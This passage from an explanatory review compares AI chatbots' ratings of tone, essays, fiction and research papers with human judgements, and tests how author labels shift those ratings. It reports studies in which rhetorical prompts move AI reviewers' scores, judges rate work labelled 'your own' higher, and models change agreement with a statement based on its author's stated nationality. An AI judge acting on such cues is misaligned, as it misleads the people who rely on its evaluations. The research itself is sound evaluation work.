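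Agreement between the model and the experts varied widely by question. It was highest (0.86) on whether the helper had encouraged the other person to say more, usually by asking questions, and was also high on practical advice (0.74). It was lowest on whether the helper had dismissed the other person's emotions, at 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts.

That weak result matters to someone who fears sounding cold, because a dismissive remark can look friendly. In one conversation, the helper wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but three others read it as validation, encouragement or understanding. The model's judgement matched the experts'. The exact value of the model's low overall score is uncertain, because it comes from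 only 50 conversations and kappa can be low when one answer is much more common than the others.

### Implied attitude, irony and other languages

Some sentences express an opinion without an obviously emotional word. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied such language in transcripts of TED talks. Twenty-four linguistics students decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing. A trained linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and the researchers used those labels as the reference for three open models.

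The task was hard even for people. The students' agreement with each other was 0.38 on whether a sentence was evaluative and only 0.19 to 0.23 on the kind of evaluation. For example, the linguist and one student read "We have knowledge" as a favourable assessment, while another student read it as a plain fact. The models' agreement with the linguist was 0.30 to 0.35 on whether a sentence was evaluative and 0.23 to 0.47 on the kind of evaluation. Imamovic and colleagues concluded that neither the students' labels nor the models' were reliable enough to train other software on.

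These figures probably make tone look harder to judge than it is. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose the label for things and another the label for behaviour. They may have heard the same tone and disagreed only about which category of a linguistic theory applied. The students were also not native English speakers and could not discuss their disagreements. The models were weaker than those in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, and the reference was one person's opinion.

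The models recognised 84% to 90% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled as expressing a feeling, but only 16% to 22% of those judging a person, which they often labelled as feelings. A model could make a similar mistake with the manager's email. "The sales figures in section two are out of date" describes numbers, but the colleague who chose them may take it as criticism.

Agreement was higher in a Polish study that asked a simpler question. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two people and the model DeepSeek-V3 decide which of 24 labels, such as "sad", "ironic" or "offensive", suited a passage. The agreement score was 0.79 between the two people, and 0.82 and 0.80 between the model and each of them. This measure does not correct for chance, so labels that suit nearly every text can raise it. The annotators also mostly corrected the model's labels,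 which could have drawn them towards its answers, but agreement fell only slightly when they worked without seeing those labels.

A combined figure for 24 labels gives little information about irony. Langner and colleagues also trained smaller models to copy DeepSeek's labels. These scored between 0.62 and 0.81 on "ironic" and between 0.87 and 0.92 on "positive", where 1 is a perfect copy. Irony was harder to copy, perhaps partly because it is rarer, but the scores do not measure how often DeepSeek recognised it correctly.

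### Whether human disagreement predicts a model's error

Across the three English studies, models agreed less with the human reference on tasks where people agreed less with one another:

| What the judges rated | Agreement among people | Agreement of models with the reference | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.96 | average of 10 people |
| Toxicity | 0.68 | 0.91–0.94 | average of 15 people |
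| Empathy, typical question | 0.58 | 0.60 | median of 3 experts |
| Evaluative language | 0.19–0.38 | 0.23–0.47 | one linguist |

These are different coefficients, though all of them correct for chance. The last column also explains part of the decline, because averaging the ratings of ten or fifteen people reduces the effect of personal leanings, which remain in one linguist's labels. The models lower in the table were also older or smaller. The order of the tasks is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps between their scores mean little.

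Kumar and colleagues provide a better test, because the same experts and the same model answered all 21 questions. The model generally agreed more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other (correlation 0.67). Differences in expert agreement therefore account for about 45% of the variation in the model's agreement with them (0.67 squared). For the crowdworkers, the correlation was only 0.17.

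Some of this connection arises because the experts' median is a less certain target when they disagree, so any judge will seem to miss it more often. A low score on such a question may mean that the model misread the text, or that the text has no single correct reading.

Human agreement on a question does not reliably predict how well a model will do on it. The experts agreed moderately about dismissed emotions, where the model nearly failed. They agreed poorly (0.29 for the middle pair) on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experience, yet the model's agreement with their median rating was 0.59. In the TED study, the students agreed most on whether a sentence was evaluative, while the models came closest to the linguist on sentences about feelings. Human disagreement is still a useful warning sign, but a model needs to be tested on the particular question.

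### What a rating can tell the manager

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to rate an email's warmth from 1 to 7, and it answers 3. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same scale for workplace emails, with 4 as neutral or mixed. Agreement on empathy between two people and Gemini 3 Flash was about 0.6, but all three rated only four of the same emails, which is too few to establish how accurate such a rating is.

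Recent models' ratings of simple sentences typically differed from human ratings by 0.4 to 0.6 points, and the error on an email is probably larger. A 3 suggests that many readers would find the email neutral or slightly cool, but the manager shouldn't treat it as meaningfully different from a 4. A 1 or a 2 would be a stronger reason to revise the email.

Specific questions may be more useful than a single score. In the empathy study, the model was most reliable about things visible in the text, such as questions and advice. The manager could ask a chatbot whether the email thanks the colleague or mentions anything good about the draft. The email contains no thanks, and its only positive comment is "The rest is fine". The manager may well appreciate the work without saying so. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026)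 found that people often feel empathy but fail to express it.

A second chatbot may give the opposite advice. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people and models wrote emails as a human-resources officer in a game, and other models judged them. One email, written to refuse a new employee's request for a private office, mentioned his higher salary. Grok 4 Fast counted this as part of the email's warmth and positive framing, while Gemini 3 Flash called it "slightly condescending and transactional". The researchers agreed with Gemini's judgement but did not ask a panel of readers. Even among the most capable models, agreement on whether an email had achieved its purpose was only about 0.5, compared with 0.96 or more on the tone of single sentences.

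Letting the chatbot rewrite the whole email carries a different risk, which is that the result may seem cold or insincere. The rewrites in the same study made people's emails more formal and more empathetic. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared feedback that people and models wrote on performances such as piano playing. The models relied heavily on hedging and indirectness, even where people preferred compliments and signs of interest. Zhao and Hawkins warn that such language can seem cold or insincere, but it doesn't always, since readers preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons. For this email, a true sentence about what the colleague did well might help more than a softer request.

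A recipient's own reaction is harder to predict than the average reader's. In one of the empathy study's collections, the people who had described their troubles also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions, agreement with these recipients was only 0.11 for experts, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both rated generously, which would make them look more alike than they were. Still, a model that has learned to rate like an expert may predict a recipient's feelings poorly.

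Those conversations were between strangers, whereas the colleague knows the manager. Someone used to three-line emails may notice nothing unusual in this one, while someone whose last draft was harshly criticized may read "The rest is fine" as grudging. In the invented panel, two of the ten readers rated the email 2 and two rated it 5. Even a chatbot's perfect prediction of the average would not show which of them the colleague resembles, though the manager might know.

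## Chatbot ratings of quality compared with human judgements

The average reader's reaction is a workable standard for judging tone. Quality has no equivalent, so researchers use substitutes such as a teacher's marks, experts' preferences or an editor's decision to publish. By these standards, chatbots can rank research papers roughly correctly when the papers differ widely in quality. Their scores depend heavily on the model and its instructions, and telling one good text from another is much harder.

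### Essay marks

A chatbot's marks can differ from a teacher's in several ways, and some are easier to correct than others. In this invented example, a teacher and three judges mark five essays out of 10:

| Essay | Teacher | Severe judge | Cautious judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 6.0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6.4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 6.6 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 6 |
| E | 9 | 7 | 7.2 | 9 |
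| Average error | | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Correlation with teacher | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The severe judge has the largest error, but adding two points to each of its marks reproduces the teacher's exactly. The cautious judge also ranks the essays in the same order as the teacher, but its marks span only 1.2 points, so a random error of half a point could change the order. The erratic judge gives the same average mark as the teacher, but no simple adjustment would correct its marks.

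Chatbots differ in how severely they mark. In Sunkavalli's test on Brazilian practice essays, two models' averages were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Chatbots also commonly keep their marks within a narrow range. For *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of his own texts, including an exam answer and an assignment for a teaching certificate. All 10,944 marks fell between 2.5 and 6.8 out of 10. Popov had chosen texts that he considered not very good, so a narrow range was partly justified. But Claude gave one of three marks (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) in 76% of its replies, which is too coarse to separate students of similar ability.

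Claude's marks also depended on how it received the text. Its average for the exam answer was 3.56 when Popov sent the text through an online service, 5.57 when another Claude model passed it on, and 4.77 when Claude opened it as a file. Repeated marks within each set-up varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.43. A teacher who checked a mark by asking again in the same way would therefore get a similar mark and miss the two-point difference between set-ups.

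The prompt can change how harshly a chatbot rates papers without improving how well it ranks them. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares five models' ratings of 120 papers with the official reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers' average was 4.8. With a standard prompt, all five models gave higher average ratings than the reviewers, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, but with a strict prompt, three of them gave lower averages than the reviewers. For the most generous model, the strict prompt lowered the average rating from 7.7 to 6.5, but the rank correlation with the reviewers' scores barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46. A single rating from a chatbot therefore means little until someone has compared that chatbot's ratings with known ones.

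High overall agreement can hide unequal treatment of different writers. If a chatbot matched the teacher on 90 essays by native speakers but took a point off each of ten essays by learners of English, its average error would be only 0.1 points. To find the problem, a school would have to compare the chatbot's marks for the two groups on essays that the teacher had rated equally, and even that would fail if the teacher had the same bias. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Yuan and colleagues found some evidence that an early AI reviewer of machine-learning papers was biased against non-native speakers when it assessed clarity and potential impact. That system is older than ChatGPT, so the result is a reason to test current models but doesn't show how they behave.

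### Fiction and the choice of readers

For fiction, a judge's score depends on whose preferences serve as the standard, and a judge can do well for a poor reason. Imagine one with no literary sense at all that can recognise AI phrasing and always picks the other text. The preferences reported in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* show how often it would agree with readers:

| AI texts in the comparison | Agreement with experts | Agreement with lay readers |
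|---|---|---|
| By prompted models | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| By models trained further on books | 37.8% | 31.1% |

The hypothetical judge uses the same method on both collections. It appears to assess quality well on the first when measured against experts' judgements, but does worse than random guessing on the second. An agreement rate of 82.7% therefore does not show that a judge has detected the qualities the experts valued.

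Comparing only texts from the same kind of author removes this shortcut, but the remaining differences may be small. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, readers agreed so little about stories by leading models (0.070) that it is hard to say what a good judge would have chosen.

### What agreement with an expert can show

A simple calculation shows how much agreement even an excellent judge could reach. Treat each expert's mark as the sum of a part that all the experts share and a personal part. Let r be the proportion of the variation in marks that comes from the shared part, and assume that the personal parts are unrelated. Two experts' marks then correlate at r. A judge that reported the shared part exactly would correlate with any single expert at

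r / √r = √r

because its marks have only the shared part in common with the expert's.

| Correlation between two experts (r) | Highest correlation of such a judge with one expert (√r) |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |

If the 0.070 for the model-written stories can be treated roughly as a correlation, a judge whose ratings matched the readers' shared view perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.26 with any one reader. When experts disagree, a low correlation with one of them is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unreliable.

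AI judges are commonly said to agree with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agree with each other. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites an AI reviewer whose scores fit this description. Under the assumptions above, such a judge is as good a guide to the reviewers' shared view as one more reviewer would be. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.40, the judge's scores also correlate with a reviewer's at about 0.40, well below the possible 0.63 in the same table.

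An AI judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other is also not necessarily a better judge than they are. On one set of technical answers, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.62 between the best AI judge and the human labels, compared with 0.56 among the people. On a broader set of chatbot answers, the best AI judge reached only 0.75, compared with 0.92 among the people.

High agreement is also hard to interpret, because the formula doesn't identify what the experts' marks have in common. Experts might all like polished sentences and disagree about everything deeper. A judge that measured only polish would then reach the maximum of √r, as would a judge of real merit if merit were what the experts shared. Averaging marks from more experts would not help, since the average would also favour polish. Researchers need evidence from outside the experts' marks to tell the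 two judges apart.

### Economics papers and the journals that published them

One such source is the journal that accepted a paper. In a 2026 study in *Economica*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected ten recent articles from each of 100 ranked economics journals, 100 articles from unranked journals and 120 AI-generated papers. They removed the authors' and journals' names and gave the full texts to four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model acted as a referee for one of the field's top five journals and rated every paper three times, from 1 ("definite reject") to 6 ("accept as is").

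All four models gave lower ratings to papers from lower-ranked journals. Papers from journals ranked 26 to 100 generally scored up to about half a point below those from the top 25, and papers from unranked journals scored 0.8 to 1.2 points below. For comparison, the standard deviation of each model's ratings was between 0.56 and 0.77. This result is stronger than earlier evidence based on less text. Gemma's ratings were nearly flat across journals when it was given 1% of each paper but sloped clearly when it was given half or all of it, so the ratings evidently depended on more than the opening lines.

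As recommendations, however, the ratings were far too generous. GPT-4o mini averaged 3.69, Gemma 3.74, Claude 4.77 and Llama 5.72, the last of which is close to accepting everything unchanged. Each model recommended something other than rejection for more than 90% of the papers from ranked journals. By contrast, the top five journals in the early 2010s received more than 5,800 submissions a year and published about 300 articles. Pataranutaporn and colleagues reply that the models may have assessed most of these published papers as worth revising, or may rate everything too high. Either way, the differences between papers' ratings remain informative, and the researchers advise editors to set their own threshold and combine it with expert judgement.

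Journal rank is also a rough measure of a paper's quality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that many articles in top journals attract fewer citations than articles in middling ones, but they reply that such exceptions matter less because their result concerns averages over many papers. This is fair, but it doesn't show what the models' ratings were based on. Articles in leading journals may share a style or a choice of topics, and a model could learn those. Economists also usually circulate drafts long before publication, so an earlier version could have been in a model's training data even though the published article was too new. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* compares models' ratings with human evaluations of the papers rather than with journal rank.

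Disagreement between experts complicates comparisons of chatbot ratings with human judgements, and the results vary. According to *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), with good prompts, models' scores for journal articles correlate weakly to moderately with expert judgements, depending on the field.

The ratings of AI-generated papers suggest that chatbots can mistake polish for quality. Three of the four models rated these papers about the same as, or slightly below, papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of the journals, but GPT-4o mini rated them about half a point above papers from the top 25 journals. The adjustment for length may have raised that figure a good deal, because the AI papers averaged 1,427 words and the whole collection averaged more than 12,000. It is still a poor result for a model meant to identify work fit for the best journals. All four models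 are now old, and the study can't show whether their successors would make the same mistake.

### Planted errors and later outcomes

Researchers can test a judge by damaging a text in a known way, so that they know which version is better. If they insert a false step into a proof, the original is better whatever experts think of the topic, and a judge that prefers the damaged version is wrong. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind by Liu and Shah, in which a language model found about half of the errors planted in short papers. When asked which of two abstracts was better, it was wrong more often than right. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those rates are out of date, but the method still works. It can only test for faults that someone can insert on purpose, and a dull story may not contain any.

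Another solution is to wait and see where papers are published. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o finance papers from conferences held in 2024 and asked it to score each one on four qualities and overall. Two years later, they checked which papers had appeared in the top three finance journals. The model's training data ended before the first conference. When they gave it each paper's title and authors and asked whether the paper had been published, it answered that it did not know for 90% of them. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain its success.

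Papers that scored one standard deviation higher overall were 44% more likely to be published, after an adjustment for the authors' reputations. The four separate scores differed in how well they predicted publication. The table gives the factor by which the odds of publication changed when a score rose by one standard deviation, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the study's coefficients:

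| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 (1.0–3.9) | 2.0 (1.1–3.5) |
| Clarity of writing and organisation | 1.9 (1.2–3.2) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Originality | 0.9 (0.6–1.4) | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) |
| Significance | 0.9 (0.5–1.4) | 1.5 (0.8–2.6) |

Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. They reason that a referee can check an argument against the paper itself, whereas importance depends on the state of the field and what its members value. Giving GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance did not make its scores for originality or significance more predictive.

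The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Only 18 of the 276 papers reached a top journal, so the intervals are wide, and GPT-5's score for significance could be nearly as useful as its score for correctness. A test on accounting papers showed a similar pattern but included only five successes. The study included no model later than GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

The range of quality among the papers also matters. In the economics study, ratings of originality and impact fell with journal rank, most clearly for Gemma. Those papers came from journals ranging from the leading ones to the hundredth-ranked, whereas the finance papers had all been selected for prestigious conferences. GPT-4o gave the finance papers an average of 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. Ranking a few hundred strong papers by importance is harder than telling a leading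 journal's articles from an obscure one's, and human referees also disagree widely about such rankings.

Later outcomes such as publication also reflect editors' tastes, and journals have rejected papers that later became classics. If editors favour clear prose and a model rates it highly, the model's clarity scores will predict publication whether or not clarity makes the research better. The advantage of using later outcomes is that GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned them in training, because every published paper in the sample appeared after its training data ended.

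### Longer texts

A longer essay may develop its argument further, so preferring longer texts isn't always a bias. To test for bias more cleanly, Yang and colleagues padded chatbot answers with a fixed piece of harmless, generic text that added nothing of value. Their measure of bias towards wordiness was 0.547 for the weakest judge, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models, released in 2025 and 2026. The stronger judges still showed some bias, and they sometimes changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

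Length also affected older models' ratings of research papers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that ratings rose with length up to about 23,000 words, nearly twice the average, and then fell, even among papers from similarly ranked journals. This pattern may partly reflect the extra analyses in longer papers.

Length can also distort studies of how well AI *writes* reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. On papers from ICLR, it covered 52% of the human reviewers' combined concerns, while one human reviewer covered 27% of the others'. Once the researchers controlled for length, the GPT model and the human reviewers were about equal. A longer list includes more real problems partly because it contains more guesses, and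 the paper's author has to work through all of them.

### AI reviews against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes a bold claim for AI judgement. The study used 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve a draft before they submit it to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 compared each AI review with the human one.

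GPT-5.5 compared AI reviews of manuscripts with expert reviews. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from an AI, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. A separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments for the AI (5.5%) and 152 of 956 for the experts (15.9%).

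Because an AI judge may prefer another AI's prose, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage after the rewriting, and also when only reviews of similar length were compared. The editors' choices also favoured the AI reviews, but their 87% is a rough figure because it comes from three editors and perhaps as few as ten different pairs.

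A stronger objection is that the judges could not tell whether a criticism was sound. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they may have rewarded reviews for being specific and confident. GPT-5.5 did not see the manuscripts in the main comparison either. When King and Worthington later supplied them, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026). Together with the check of claims, this makes it unlikely that the AI won by inventing impressive faults, although no human judge had the manuscript when comparing the two reviews.

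Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that a language model drew up the areas on which the reviews were compared, that the collection contained little qualitative research, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The first point weakens the scores for each area more than the overall preferences. The other two limit how far the result generalizes. Erz still agrees that models review papers very well, and he has one review his own drafts before he shows them to colleagues.

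King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, which is a conflict of interest, but the result hardly flatters the service.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists rate each criticism in human and AI reviews. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the weakest on 73.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched or beat the best on only about a third. King and Worthington themselves cite two recent studies that conflict with each other. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. These studies used different models, fields and judges, so they don't refute the Harvard result, but a win rate near 100% is unlikely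 to hold everywhere.

Turner also points out that helping an author differs from deciding what a journal should publish. An author loses only a few minutes to a wrong criticism but can lose a publication to a wrong verdict. The psychologist Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies. Bloom wished he had consulted it sooner, and he could use its advice without trusting its verdict. King and Worthington did not test editorial decisions or whether the authors' revisions improved their papers.

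## Experiments that change only the stated author

Comparing a chatbot's verdicts with those of experts shows how closely they match, but not what produced the chatbot's verdicts. Researchers can test whether the stated author influences a judge by giving the judge the same text twice and changing only the author label. If the verdicts differ more than they do when the question is repeated with the same label, the change of label caused the difference.

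### A literary style test

Haverals and Martin report the largest effect in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2025, revised September 2026). In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose which of two passages better matched the intended style. The passages had no author labels, correct labels, or swapped labels.

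| Author labels | Models choosing the AI passage | People choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Swing from correct to swapped | 34.3 points | 13.7 points |

Without labels, the models had no preference overall. The 34.3-point swing measures the effect of changing both labels at once, since the AI passage gains a human label and the other passage loses one. Compared with the blind condition, the AI passage did 19.6 points worse with correct labels and 14.7 points better with swapped labels. All thirteen models reacted more strongly to the labels than the people did.

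The original labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Queneau invented these exercises, so a judge could reasonably expect a good match from him, which could explain some of the swing. To check this, Haverals and Martin tested the models again with the labels "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI", and then with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The swing was about as large both times. They did not repeat this check with people, so Queneau's fame may explain some of the swing in people's judgements.

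One exercise is a lipogram, a text that must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check it for mistakes. Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 comparisons with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped, in 6 of 33 comparisons instead of 12 of 31. GPT-4o mini praised GPT-4's version for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". The numbers are small, but they suggest that a human label can make models overlook a plain mistake.

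In a second study, fourteen models each wrote their own versions of the 30 exercises, and all fourteen judged the results against Queneau's. The swing was 25.8 points, so the effect is not specific to GPT-4's writing. Haverals and Martin also compared each model's verdicts on the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The model switched its choice of passage in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Together with the swing, this implies that the judge chose whichever passage was labelled human in about 29% of cases and whichever was labelled AI in about 3%.

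### File names and marks out of ten

Effects on marks can be much smaller. Popov, whose test of three late-2026 models on four of his own texts also revealed their narrow range of marks, had designed it to measure the effect of a file name. The neutral name was "Document", and the other five added "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each model marked each text 152 times under each name. The table shows how far each name moved the average mark from the neutral one, calculated from the differences Popov reports:

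| File name | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The judge's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| A rival family | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

A person's name raised the average mark from all three models. A chatbot's name lowered the average for GPT and Gemini, but any name raised it for Claude. None of the models consistently favoured its own family's name.

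The effects on individual texts were larger than these averages. Putting Claude's name on a file instead of a rival's raised Claude's mark for the exam answer by 0.75 points but lowered it by 0.56 for an extract from a book and by 0.49 for an article on chess. These effects nearly cancel, so the average is −0.10. Gemini marked the exam answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but marked the book extract 0.35 points lower. The largest gap between two file names for one text was 0.85 points, in Claude's marks for the book extract. That is nearly half of the 1.9 points between Claude's average marks for the best and worst of the four texts.

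Four texts by one writer are a narrow basis for general conclusions, so Popov ran a second experiment. The same three companies' models wrote 90 texts from 30 briefs, including academic explanations, general essays and reports. The judges gave these texts 25,920 marks under eight file names. This time all three judges gave lower marks when the file had a chatbot's name on it than when it had a human's, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. About 18% of the variation that file names caused in Claude's marks was the same from one text to the next, compared with about 63% for the other two judges. A school therefore could not correct Claude's marks by adding a fixed amount to the mark of every file with a chatbot's name on it.

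The effect also depends on how the file name reaches the model. The online service that Popov used strips file names from uploads, so he put them in the prompt. In a small additional test on the exam answer, using Claude's own name raised the mark Claude gave by 0.69 points through that service. It made almost no difference when another Claude model passed on the text, and lowered the mark by 0.28 points when Claude opened a file. These figures come from one model and one text, but they are a reason not to assume that Popov's averages apply to an essay someone uploads to a chatbot.

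### "Your own" and "another language model"

A chatbot's name can also carry a reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised marks and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but both may have been responding to the names. To avoid this problem, Chae and colleagues left out names and told each judge that it was looking at "your own selection" or at one by "another language model".

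The researchers also removed writing style from the test by having each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pick 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The judges rated these sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. For each judge, the researchers paired sets it had picked with sets by other models that it had rated about equally when it saw no label.

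Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled "another language model". Who had actually chosen the set made no measurable difference. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled sets, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores for sets labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both.

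When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10, labelling proposals as the judge's own raised their overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered their feasibility scores by 0.12. The models Popov tested did not consistently prefer their own families. One possible reason for the difference is that "your own" states the connection outright, whereas the model has to infer it from a file name such as "Document from Claude". Nobody has compared the two kinds of label on the same texts.

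### Nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, measured agreement with opinions rather than writing quality. Four models generated 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025.

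Without a label, agreement averaged above 90%, so a label had more room to lower a rating than to raise it. Labelling the author "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On those topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for OpenAI's o3-mini.

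The models' explanations suggest that they were no longer answering the original question. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal health care fell from 95% to zero when the author was described as American, and its explanation was that the statement did not fit the American system.

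Germani and Spitale infer that models judge a statement partly by whether it matches the views they associate with the author's country. The results across topics fit this explanation better than general hostility, since the Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics and slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement on the war in Gaza. But they did not test the explanation directly, and they suggest that companies may also have trained their models to be cautious about politics. For an essay on an uncontroversial subject, the small and inconsistent differences between "Chen" and "Sergey" are probably a better guide than these figures.

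### Famous names and institutions

Researchers have studied the effect of an author's prestige mainly in the review of academic papers. In their test of economics papers, Pataranutaporn and colleagues also gave the papers random authors and institutions. The table shows how ratings changed compared with an anonymous paper, on their scale from 1 to 6:

| Stated author or institution | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
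|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random man's name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random woman's name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

A famous name raised a paper's score by up to 0.40 points, nearly as much as the gap of up to half a point between papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 26 to 100. Famous names hardly changed Claude's scores, though MIT did. In the models where famous names did change scores, leading women gained slightly less than leading men. That might be a bias against women, or the men on the list may have been better known, since ordinary men's and women's names made little difference.

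Other studies have also found that prestige matters. Popov cites Rospocher's *Author metadata affects large language model scores in scientific peer review* (2026), which found that an author's publication record and the standing of their institution affect AI judges' decisions. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (2026), Sajeva and Merialdo attached invented CVs or famous authors' names to abstracts and found a systematic bias. In *Justice in Judgment* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues varied authors' affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history, and found a strong and consistent effect of affiliation.

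The effect may vary by field. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a low-prestige affiliation lowered quality ratings in every field tested, and the drop was over three times as large in the social sciences as in the physical sciences. Labelling the author as Black or Hispanic had no reliable effect on those ratings.

### Why the effects differ in size

Expressing each change in marks as a share of the rating scale makes the studies easier to compare:

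| Study | Change of label | Change in rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germani and Spitale | No label to "LLM" | under 1 point, 0–100 | under 1% |
| Popov, AI-written texts | Human name to chatbot's name | 0.11–0.13 points, 0–10 | about 1% |
| Chae and colleagues, proposals | "Another language model" to "your own" | 0.20 points, 1–10 | 2% |
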